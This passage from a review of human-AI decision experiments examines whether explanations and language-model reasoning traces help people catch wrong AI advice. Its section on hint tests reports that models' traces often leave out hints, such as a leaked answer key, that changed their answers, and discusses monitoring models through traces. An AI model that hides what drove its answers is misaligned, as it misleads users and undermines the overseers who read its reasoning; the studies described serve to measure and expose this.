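Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on hotel reviews. They asked 200 people to decide whether each of 16 reviews was genuine or fake, and analysed the responses of 199. Participants then saw a classifier's prediction for each review, and half also saw the words that had influenced it most, highlighted by LIME. The classifier was correct on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the 16 so that it was wrong on half of them. They did not tell participants how accurate the classifier was.

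| | Advice only | Advice and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People who saw highlights switched to correct advice more often, a borderline significant difference (*p* = 0.05). Their resistance to wrong advice did not change significantly. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people had not just become more willing to follow the AI. But their figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in resistance from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so people may have lost as much on wrong advice as they gained on correct advice.

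The explanations did not raise trust. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to right advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. In this experiment, a high trust rating was associated with a general tendency to agree with the AI, not with good judgement about when to agree.

Asking people for a first answer also changes the task. They may stick with an answer they have already given, which could explain why so few switched. A loan officer who sees the model's score as soon as they open a file has no earlier answer to stick with.

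Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that explanations had improved decisions only in experiments where the AI alone beat both the person and the team. So they used an AI about as accurate as their participants, on three datasets of review sentiment and logic questions. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. Fok and Weld point out that participants gained as much when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

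Other kinds of explanation can produce the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw only the important features, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. Both effects were statistically significant but very uncertain in size. The first could be anywhere from 0.3% to 32.9%, and the second from 1.0% to 24.6%.

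*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations in ordinary language. Adding them raised the share of cases where people relied on the AI correctly by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment produced no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

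These explanations were all added to a model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better with a model simple enough for them to follow the whole calculation. In a series of experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see how the model weighted each fact, and others saw only its prediction.

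People who saw the inner workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, which is what forward simulation tests. But they did not follow the model more closely, and people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. For example, the two-feature model priced one apartment at $1,190,000, which was $541,000 (83%) too high, and the eight-feature model overpriced it by 69%.

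The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded people. Someone busy following a sum may not ask whether the apartment is unusual. This result can be reconciled with the argument, supported by Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, that a readable model lets an expert find dangerous rules. Those experts inspected the model itself at leisure, while these participants had to judge one apartment after another.

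If explanations raise agreement mainly because people find their presence reassuring, then explanations that convey no information should raise it too. Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested such "placebo" explanations in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They drew on a finding in social psychology that people comply more readily with a request that comes with a reason, even an uninformative one. In their study, 30 people used a prototype that recommended meals. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and the third saw placebos. The placebos and the real explanations produced similar levels of trust.

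The study had about ten people in each group, too few to detect a moderate difference between real and placebo explanations. It also measured stated trust, not whether people took bad advice. Still, its result agrees with what Nguyen and colleagues found for placebo heatmaps. An experiment that compares explanations only with no explanation cannot show whether an effect comes from their content or from having something to look at.

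### Explanations that make checking cheap

Explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. People will often skip an explanation and accept the AI's answer if reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, but they will use it to check the answer if reading it takes much less work.

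They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Mazes suit this test because researchers can vary the difficulty of the task, by changing the size of the maze, separately from the difficulty of reading the explanation. When the mazes were hard and the explanation was easy to check, people who saw explanations over-relied less than those who saw only the AI's answer. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected over-reliance, which on this view is not a fixed weakness of human thinking. Participants in many earlier experiments may have had little reason to study explanations that would have saved them no effort.

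Fok and Weld generalize from such results, arguing that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. Suppose the question is whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. If the AI just answers yes, the user has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the route, she can check in seconds whether the line crosses a wall. She can then accept the answers that check out and spend her effort on the rest, so with the AI's help she may do better than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

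Small changes to the task can remove this advantage. If the line crosses a wall, the user learns only that this route fails, and another may exist. If she has to decide which of three exits is closest, seeing the route to one helps little because she still has to find the routes to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest route to all three would help, but they did not test this.

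The same kind of explanation can let people check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Ulm as his birthplace. The reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose the AI labels a film review positive and highlights a passage praising the special effects. The highlight looks convincing, but the rest of the review complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. The reader can discover this only by reading the whole review, which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

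Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations of the second kind rarely expose errors. The explanation often gives a credible reason for a wrong answer, so it doesn't look suspicious. It can also give a poor reason for a right answer, and then the user may reject advice she should have taken. Even if she is right to be suspicious, she has to solve the problem herself.

They list 29 tasks from recent experiments and mark, for each, whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

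| | Tasks | Explanation allowed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Together no better than the best alone | 21 | None |
| Together better, but also without explanations | 3 | None |
| Together better | 5 | All 5 |

The five successes came from mazes, two kinds of factual question, and two experiments in which people questioned a language model interactively. Every result fits the theory, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The evidence would be stronger if other researchers had classified the explanations before running the experiments. The maze studies come closest to this, since Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied how much effort checking took.

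Fok and Weld argue that whether an explanation is faithful matters little for a single decision. If a separate program had drawn the line through the maze after the AI guessed, the line would misrepresent how the AI reached its answer, but the user could check the answer just as well. A list of a model's thousands of weights would be faithful but wouldn't help her check the answer. A high faithfulness score is therefore little evidence that an explanation will help people decide when to follow the model. Fok and Weld limit the argument to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help an engineer debug a model.

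On this account, explanations help the loan officer less than they help the maze solver, because no explanation lets her verify that an applicant will default. She can still verify parts of an explanation. If a feature attribution puts most of the weight on a debt that the applicant has already repaid, she can check the bank statement and discount the score.

### What the user has to know already

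The officer must know something about lending to notice that a repaid debt should not count. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) develop this point into a formal argument in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They distinguish three things a person might understand about a case: the true answer, the model's answer, and whether the model is wrong. They then diagram what information can flow from one to another.

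Their first theorem is that an explanation can improve a person's prediction of the model's answer, because it comes from the model and carries information about what the model does. Their second theorem covers people who already see the model's answer, such as loan officers. An explanation computed from the model alone cannot by itself improve their judgement of the true answer or of whether the model is wrong, because any information the model had about the truth has already gone into its answer. The explanation can help only if they combine it with their own knowledge.

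Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. The alien learns from a heatmap highlighting "basketball" that the model connects this string of letters with the label "sports". It can then predict the model's output better, but it still doesn't know whether "basketball" has anything to do with sports. Its best policy is therefore to follow the model every time, which makes complementary performance impossible.

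People can use their own knowledge to recognise when a model uses the wrong information, such as a defendant's race, or uses relevant information the wrong way round, as when it treats more education as a sign that someone will reoffend. An explanation can also teach them something new. In the hotel-review data, the word "Chicago" is evidence that a review is fake, partly because people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. Most readers would mistakenly dismiss a highlight on that word as an error. This may be why highlights helped so little with the hotel reviews, where people could barely beat chance on their own.

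The theorems also explain why a result from forward simulation does not carry over to decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants got better at predicting the model but not at catching its mistakes, as one would expect if the explanation carried information only about the model.

Chen and colleagues supported the argument with an experiment in which 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw only the person's age and education, which always suggested opposite answers. A profile might describe a 24-year-old with a master's degree or a 47-year-old who had left school after middle school. The researchers wrote the AI's predictions and explanations themselves. For one group, they hid what the two facts were by labeling them feature A and feature B. This group agreed with 70.6% of the predictions, compared with 54.3% in the group that saw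 the real labels.

Chen and colleagues read this as a sign that people over-rely on AI when they lack intuitions about the task. Their own breakdown suggests a narrower conclusion. The breakdown covers the 70 people in the informed group who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both.

| Prediction | Fact named as the reason | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the person's education | Education | 90.7% |
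| Fits the person's education | Age | 83.6% |
| Fits the person's age | Age | 25.0% |
| Contradicts the person's education | Education | 22.1% |

These people would have made half of the predictions themselves and rejected the rest, so an overall agreement of a little over 50% follows almost automatically. If all the predictions had been sensible, the informed group would probably have agreed more often than the group that had facts hidden from them.

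The top two rows show the effect of the explanation, because the predictions are the same and only the stated reason differs. Agreement was 7 points higher when the reason matched what people believed. This effect is real but small compared with the gap of roughly 60 points between predictions people found sensible and ones they did not. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it cannot show that people's intuitions led them to better decisions.

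### Results across many experiments

Experiments differ in their tasks, explanations and participants. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, and there were signs of gains in tasks where they created something, such as a text. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

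Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to these results. This finding applies to the kinds of explanations researchers have mostly tested. If Fok and Weld are right, few of those let people check the AI's answer, so an average over all of them could hide a benefit from the few that did. The comparison is also between experiments that differed in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns people to see explanations or not.

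Reviews that look at explanations more directly reach similar conclusions. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, a 2022 meta-analysis suggests that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most experiments. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and describes the effects on trust as mixed. Explanations strengthened people's belief that they understood the model, but had mixed effects on their understanding when it was tested. Results conflict even for a single type of explanation. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies of feature attributions for single predictions, of which two found that the attributions improved reliance, two that they harmed it and one that they had no effect.

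Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, conclude that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust by adding explanations to models nobody can interpret. They want qualified experts to test and certify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. In Fok and Weld's kind of verification, the user instead checks each answer as it arrives. Certification would help the loan officer judge how far to trust the model in general, and so how often to follow it, but she would still have to decide which of today's 40 recommendations to overrule.

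### Telling people about a model's limits

Developers could also tell users in advance where a model is weak. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people from the UK, chosen to resemble its population in age, sex and region. Each person looked at 15 pictures of skin marks. Every picture came with a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of melanoma, a second score for how familiar this kind of picture was to the model, and a heatmap.

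Participants received one of five introductions. One had no example predictions. Three others had two confident examples, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth had one of each and a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same skin mark could change the prediction a great deal. For each of the 15 cases, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy. The best estimators earned a bonus. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the model's actual performance, for example the share of the 15 predictions that were right.

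People who received the warning scored higher on a check of whether they had noticed the model's limits, but the warning had only a small effect on calibration, meaning how well people's trust matched the model's performance. The calibration of case-by-case ratings differed between the group that received the warning and the group without examples on only some of the six performance measures. Which introduction people had read accounted for about 3% of the variation in calibration. The groups' scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the system no longer differed once the researchers controlled for how inclined people were to trust AI beforehand. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference.

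Ventura and colleagues found that which set of 15 cases people saw mattered much more, accounting for about 31% of the variation in the calibration of case-by-case trust. They interpret this as evidence that people noticed how good the predictions were. But much of that figure may come from how they measured calibration. If everyone rated their trust at 70 regardless of what they saw, people whose set had 70% correct predictions would seem perfectly calibrated, while people whose set had 50% correct predictions would seem 20 points off. The set of cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is a better guide to how strongly people responded to what they saw.

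People's calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. Nobody told them which predictions were right, and few lay people can recognise a melanoma from a photograph, which may help explain the lack of improvement. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so they hardly distinguished between the three.

All participants in the experiment saw the same scores and heatmaps, and none had to decide whether a skin mark needed a doctor. The experiment therefore tests how a warning affects people's judgements, not what they would do. Participants learned from the warning that the model could be unstable, but not which of the 15 predictions were, so those who took it seriously could lower their trust in all of them without knowing which to doubt.

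## Experiments on the written reasoning of language models

In most of the experiments so far, people saw a heatmap, a list of factors or a few similar cases. People who use a language model usually get prose instead. This can be a reasoning trace that the model writes before it answers, a summary of that trace, or an explanation that the same model or another one writes once the answer is fixed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead of the traces, according to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. All three kinds of prose read like an account of how the model reached its answer, although only the trace was written before the answer.

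### What a trace leaves out

The usual test of a reasoning trace's faithfulness is to add a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether the trace mentions it. Suppose a bank's language model approves a loan, then refuses it after someone adds a note to the file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the new trace covers only payslips and rent, it omits the note, the one factor known to have changed the decision.

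Turpin and colleagues introduced this hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention these features.

In 2025 Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than traces that mentioned it, so a long trace is not necessarily complete.

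Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If the answer changes to that option, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, another language model reads the trace and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

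The result is a simple share:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The five text hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of those cases. The rate varied by hint and by model. Across models, it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

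| Hint | Answers changed | Trace acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

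These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated between the studies, and the judge accepted more kinds of statements as acknowledgement. Judging the same traces with a different method, which began with a keyword search, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A rate from one study is therefore more useful for comparing models within that study than for estimating how often traces are faithful in general.

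Chance also affects the figures, because a model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. With the sixth hint, which only moved the target option to first place, just 186 answers changed. If chance alone changed about that many, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 changes in the table's first row, and in those cases the trace would have no influence from the hint to report. The true acknowledgement rate for the first-row hint could then be closer to 50% than to 35.5%.

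A trace that fails the test has left out something that mattered. Passing is weaker evidence, because the trace may still omit influences that nobody planted. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint works as a slight bias that builds up over the course of the reasoning, mostly without being mentioned, rather than at a single step that a trace could report.

An incomplete trace can still be useful. Baker and colleagues, as summarised by Young, argue that people can monitor a model through its traces as long as these correlate with the behaviour that matters for safety, even if they don't match the model's calculation. Traces that mention a stolen answer key four times in five would greatly help an engineer watching for its misuse. But the loan applicant needs the reason for one particular refusal, and she would gain nothing from a trace that left it out.

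What people can learn about the hint also depends on which text they read. In a rougher keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but it could also arise because a final answer is a short case for one option and the question did not ask about outside influences. Either way, a user who sees only the answer misses information that an engineer with the trace would have.

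Even engineers may have less to read in future, if more models learn to solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

### Reasoning that helps the model but not the reader

Developers train models to write traces mainly because this makes the answers more accurate, and a trace can do that without being easy to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared how much traces improve accuracy with how easy they are to read. They gave four small models extra training on questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. Each question came with its correct answer and one of four kinds of reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's own trace, a summary of that trace, an explanation written afterwards, or a short, correct derivation that a program assembled from the relevant facts.

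Training on R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, while the program's derivations were among the least useful for training. Readers, however, found the derivations easier to understand. A hundred people, 25 for each kind of reasoning, rated five examples on whether they could follow the steps, anticipate what came next and see why the model had reached its conclusion. R1's traces averaged 3.4 out of 5, while the program's derivations scored between 4.6 and 4.9. Readers also rated the traces as more mentally demanding, at 4.65 compared with 2.31 for the derivations.

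The study collected ratings and did not require anyone to use the reasoning, so it does not show that people understood the derivations better. The faithfulness question asked whether the reasoning agreed with the passage, not whether it matched what the model did. But the result undermines the assumption that a trace that helps a model must also make sense to people.

Better presentation can make a trace easier to understand. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides a trace into labelled phases with short summaries, which readers can open to see the original text. In a study with 18 people, readers described the model's strategy more accurately and with less perceived effort than when they had only the raw text. Felder and colleagues point out that they do not claim the trace describes the model's internal process.

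### Finding the faulty step

Someone who understands a trace may still overlook an error in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether people could find errors when the same reasoning was presented in six formats. They collected arithmetic, factual and logic problems that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Participants saw all six formats for a problem and, for each, picked the faulty step or answered that there was none. At the end, they voted for the format they liked best.

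| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on sound reasoning | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Subproblems solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

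Participants correctly located the most errors and raised the fewest false alarms with plain steps, which they also rated easiest to understand. The plan format was the most popular, but participants located little more than half of its errors and raised nearly the highest share of false alarms. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences differ from what helps them verify an answer.

The votes support a milder conclusion, that participants were fairly good judges of the formats when the question was specific. There were only 50 participants, and the plan format beat plain steps by just 13 votes to 11. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, the largest group, 16 people, chose plain steps, which matched the test results. For locating errors, the largest group, 13 people, chose ordered subproblems, which came a close second in the test. However, those who favoured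 subproblems don't seem to have realised how often that format made people see errors that weren't there.

All 50 participants had responded to class announcements at one university. Each person judged each format for errors only once, in either a sound or a faulty version, so the difference between false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% amounts to only a few answers. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors in only two formats, ordered subproblems and templates, so the averages in the last column do not all cover the same kinds of problem. The study gives good reason to test how well people detect errors in each format before choosing one, but it is too small to establish which format is best.

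*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, varied the errors in the reasoning instead of its format. Each of its 800 participants saw one picture, a short description of the situation, and a model's judgement of whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable, along with the model's reasoning. The researchers had checked that the original reasoning was sound, then produced versions that left out a necessary step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

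| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| A step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions, and trusted the system less as a result. They were much worse at noticing a missing step. When a step was missing, 39.4% reported an error, but this probably overstates how many found the gap, since 15.5% reported an error even in sound reasoning. Park and colleagues add that readers may have thought some missing steps were too obvious to state, which would be a reasonable judgement.

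Participants who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 on average, almost the same as people who had read sound reasoning, while those who reported an error rated it at 1.99. This is expected, because a reader who sees nothing wrong has no reason to discount the argument. How often each kind of error goes unnoticed is therefore the more important result. Participants both missed the error and gave a high rating for agreement or trust in 27.5% of cases with a missing step, 14.5% of cases with a contradiction and 13.0% of cases with an invention.

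Agreement with the verdict correlated strongly with trust in the system (0.82), and people who agreed were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues avoid concluding that agreement makes people inattentive, since finding an error may instead lead people to disagree.

The researchers also varied the tone, adding words such as "definitely" to make the reasoning sound confident or "perhaps" to make it sound hedged. People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged examples, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, but gave nearly the same trust ratings to all three. A developer who measured only trust would have concluded that tone made no difference. However, the error-reporting rates average about 46%, which suggests that they include the sound reasoning as well as the three flawed kinds. Part of the drop may therefore be due to fewer false alarms. If so, confident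 wording made people less inclined to report errors, but not necessarily worse at recognising them.

Models used as checkers also often miss omitted steps. Six models given the same reasoning caught between 70% and 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. Prompting specifically for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but it also led to half of the sound examples being flagged. Omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the models' unaltered reasoning.

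### One-sided and two-sided explanations

Participants in those two studies looked for errors in the reasoning, but most users want to know whether the answer is right. Palod and colleagues tested whether people could judge this for problems they could hardly solve alone. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and showed them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. DeepSeek-R1 had answered half of them correctly. Participants judged each answer right or wrong and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

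Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only R1's answer. Each of the others also saw either R1's trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer, or a two-sided explanation that gave arguments for and against it. A different model wrote both kinds of explanation after R1 had answered.

Palod and colleagues report the share of right answers that people accepted, and the share of accepted answers that were right. Half of the answers were right, so the share of wrong answers accepted follows from these:

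wrong answers accepted = right answers accepted × (1 − *r*) / *r*,

where *r* is the share of accepted answers that were right. With a trace, people accepted 76.0% of the right answers, and 57.9% of the answers they accepted were right. They therefore accepted 76.0% × 42.1 / 57.9 = 55.3% of the wrong ones.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly | Found the text helpful |
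|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.4% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.3% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.5% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

The paper's abstract calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept answers whether right or wrong. It adds that only two-sided explanations truly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper's results do not support these claims about traces. A trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2. In another table, people accepted 54.2% of wrong answers without a trace and 54.0% with one. People who saw traces judged as many answers correctly as people who saw two-sided explanations.

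The description fits one-sided explanations somewhat better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points. But they also raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points, so they still gave readers some information. Only two-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers while clearly lowering acceptance of wrong ones.

All of these differences are uncertain. Each percentage in the first two columns comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, and somewhat more because each person made several judgements. The effect of traces on right answers barely exceeds this margin, and the drop in wrong answers accepted with two-sided explanations, from 53.4% to 46.9%, is well within it.

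Even if the figures were exact, the better kind of explanation would depend on how often the model is right. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and people accept right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. Readers of traces would then judge about 73% of answers correctly, and readers of two-sided explanations about 66%. If the model were right only 20% of the time, the figures would be 51% for traces and 56% for two-sided explanations. Arguments against an answer are most useful when the answer is likely to be wrong. With the model that is right 90% of the time, both groups would do better by accepting every answer, since they would then be correct 90% of the time.

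The last column of the table shows that people's opinion of an explanation depends little on its origin. People were asked whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They were most likely to say yes to the one-sided explanations, which came from a model that had not produced the answer, and least likely to the traces, which R1 had written while working out the answer. In the terms used earlier, readers were rating plausibility.

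People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful, but only 35.6% of the others. This rule had some merit, since the published figures imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful-seeming traces were wrong, compared with about 45% of those with helpful-seeming ones. A muddled trace may be a sign that the question was hard for the model, much as silly-looking heatmaps revealed wrong answers in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment. But it is a weak sign, and people relied on it too much. Because they accepted most answers with helpful-seeming traces, they judged only 55.8% of those answers correctly, compared with 66.7% of the others.

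A written argument can also sway people on questions they could judge for themselves. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found answers to common-sense questions, and the ratings shifted when people saw a language model's arguments for the answer, against it, or both. An argument against a right answer can therefore also do harm. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who said they already knew how to solve a problem, those who saw only the answer judged 80.0% correctly, compared with 61.5% for those who saw both sides. These figures rest on few judgements because the study deliberately recruited people who would rarely know the solution, but a reader who already knows the answer has little to gain from a case against it.

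### When readers can check the argument

Text persuades people easily, but *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that it can still improve their decisions, depending on the task. Although an earlier version of the paper presented the results as a general warning about persuasive explanations, the revised version concludes that no single kind of support was best for everything the researchers tested.

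They began with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a three-by-three grid of shapes. In the first experiment, 27 students gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their choice each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was about the same, 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence did not change when they saw the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

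Two further experiments gave each kind of support to a separate group of 20 students. One used the visual puzzles, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, in which people read a short argument and answer a question about it. In both experiments, the AI was right on six of the ten problems.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Puzzles answered correctly | Logic questions answered correctly | AI's logic errors corrected |
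|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.5% | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 57.0% | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| The model's probability for each option | 60.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Heatmap | 55.0% | – | – |
| Explanation by a human expert | – | 55.5% | 36.2% |

On the puzzles, none of the additions improved significantly on the AI's answer alone. People who read an explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors and people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, but Cohen and colleagues do not treat the differences in error correction as established because the groups were so small. On the logic questions, the model's explanations produced by far the best results. Readers accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They scored 72.5%, while the AI alone would have scored 60%. The experiment had no group that worked without AI, but people who saw only the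 AI's answer did much worse than the explanation group, so unaided students probably would not have matched it either.

This fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps when the reader can use it to verify the answer. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the original argument. A reader checking a verbal description of a visual pattern has to translate it back into shapes, which may be as much work as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar mismatch between words and pictures as one possible cause. They note that the two experiments also differed in the models, the quality of the explanations and the probabilities, which were often spread over several options in the puzzles but were very high for some wrong answers to the logic questions. Their data cannot separate these causes.

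A larger, preregistered study gives reason for caution about the logic result. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten LSAT-style problems with an AI's answer alone, with a summary of its reasoning trace beside the answer, or with the full trace before the answer. People who saw summaries did no better than people who saw only the answer, although they trusted the AI more and found it more pleasant to use. People who saw the full traces, which were long and came from an open-weight model, did worse.

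So the gain in the smaller experiment did not come from pairing a verbal problem with text alone. The content of the text may partly explain the difference. Cohen and colleagues used explanations written to justify an answer, which a reader can test as an argument. A trace can include dead ends and repetition, and a summary describes a search that the reader cannot easily repeat. Cohen and colleagues also had a much smaller sample, with 20 students in each group, so part of their large gain may be luck.

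People in all three of Fernandes and colleagues' groups greatly overestimated how well they had done. Further analysis linked the overestimates to how pleasant people found the interaction, not to how much they trusted the AI. The researchers suggest that interfaces should ask people for their own reasoning first, but they did not test this.

Explanations help less when readers can't verify the answer from the information they are given. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people a few facts about a student or an adult and asked whether the student had passed a course or the adult earned more than a certain amount. A language model supplied a prediction, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. No explanation can prove that a particular 17-year-old passed,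 so readers can judge only whether it sounds reasonable.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none. More persuasive wording did not further increase reliance on the AI, and the extreme version seems to have put some readers off. In an exploratory analysis, much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a study of more than 200 people, found almost no difference in stated trust between deliberately misleading explanations and honest ones.

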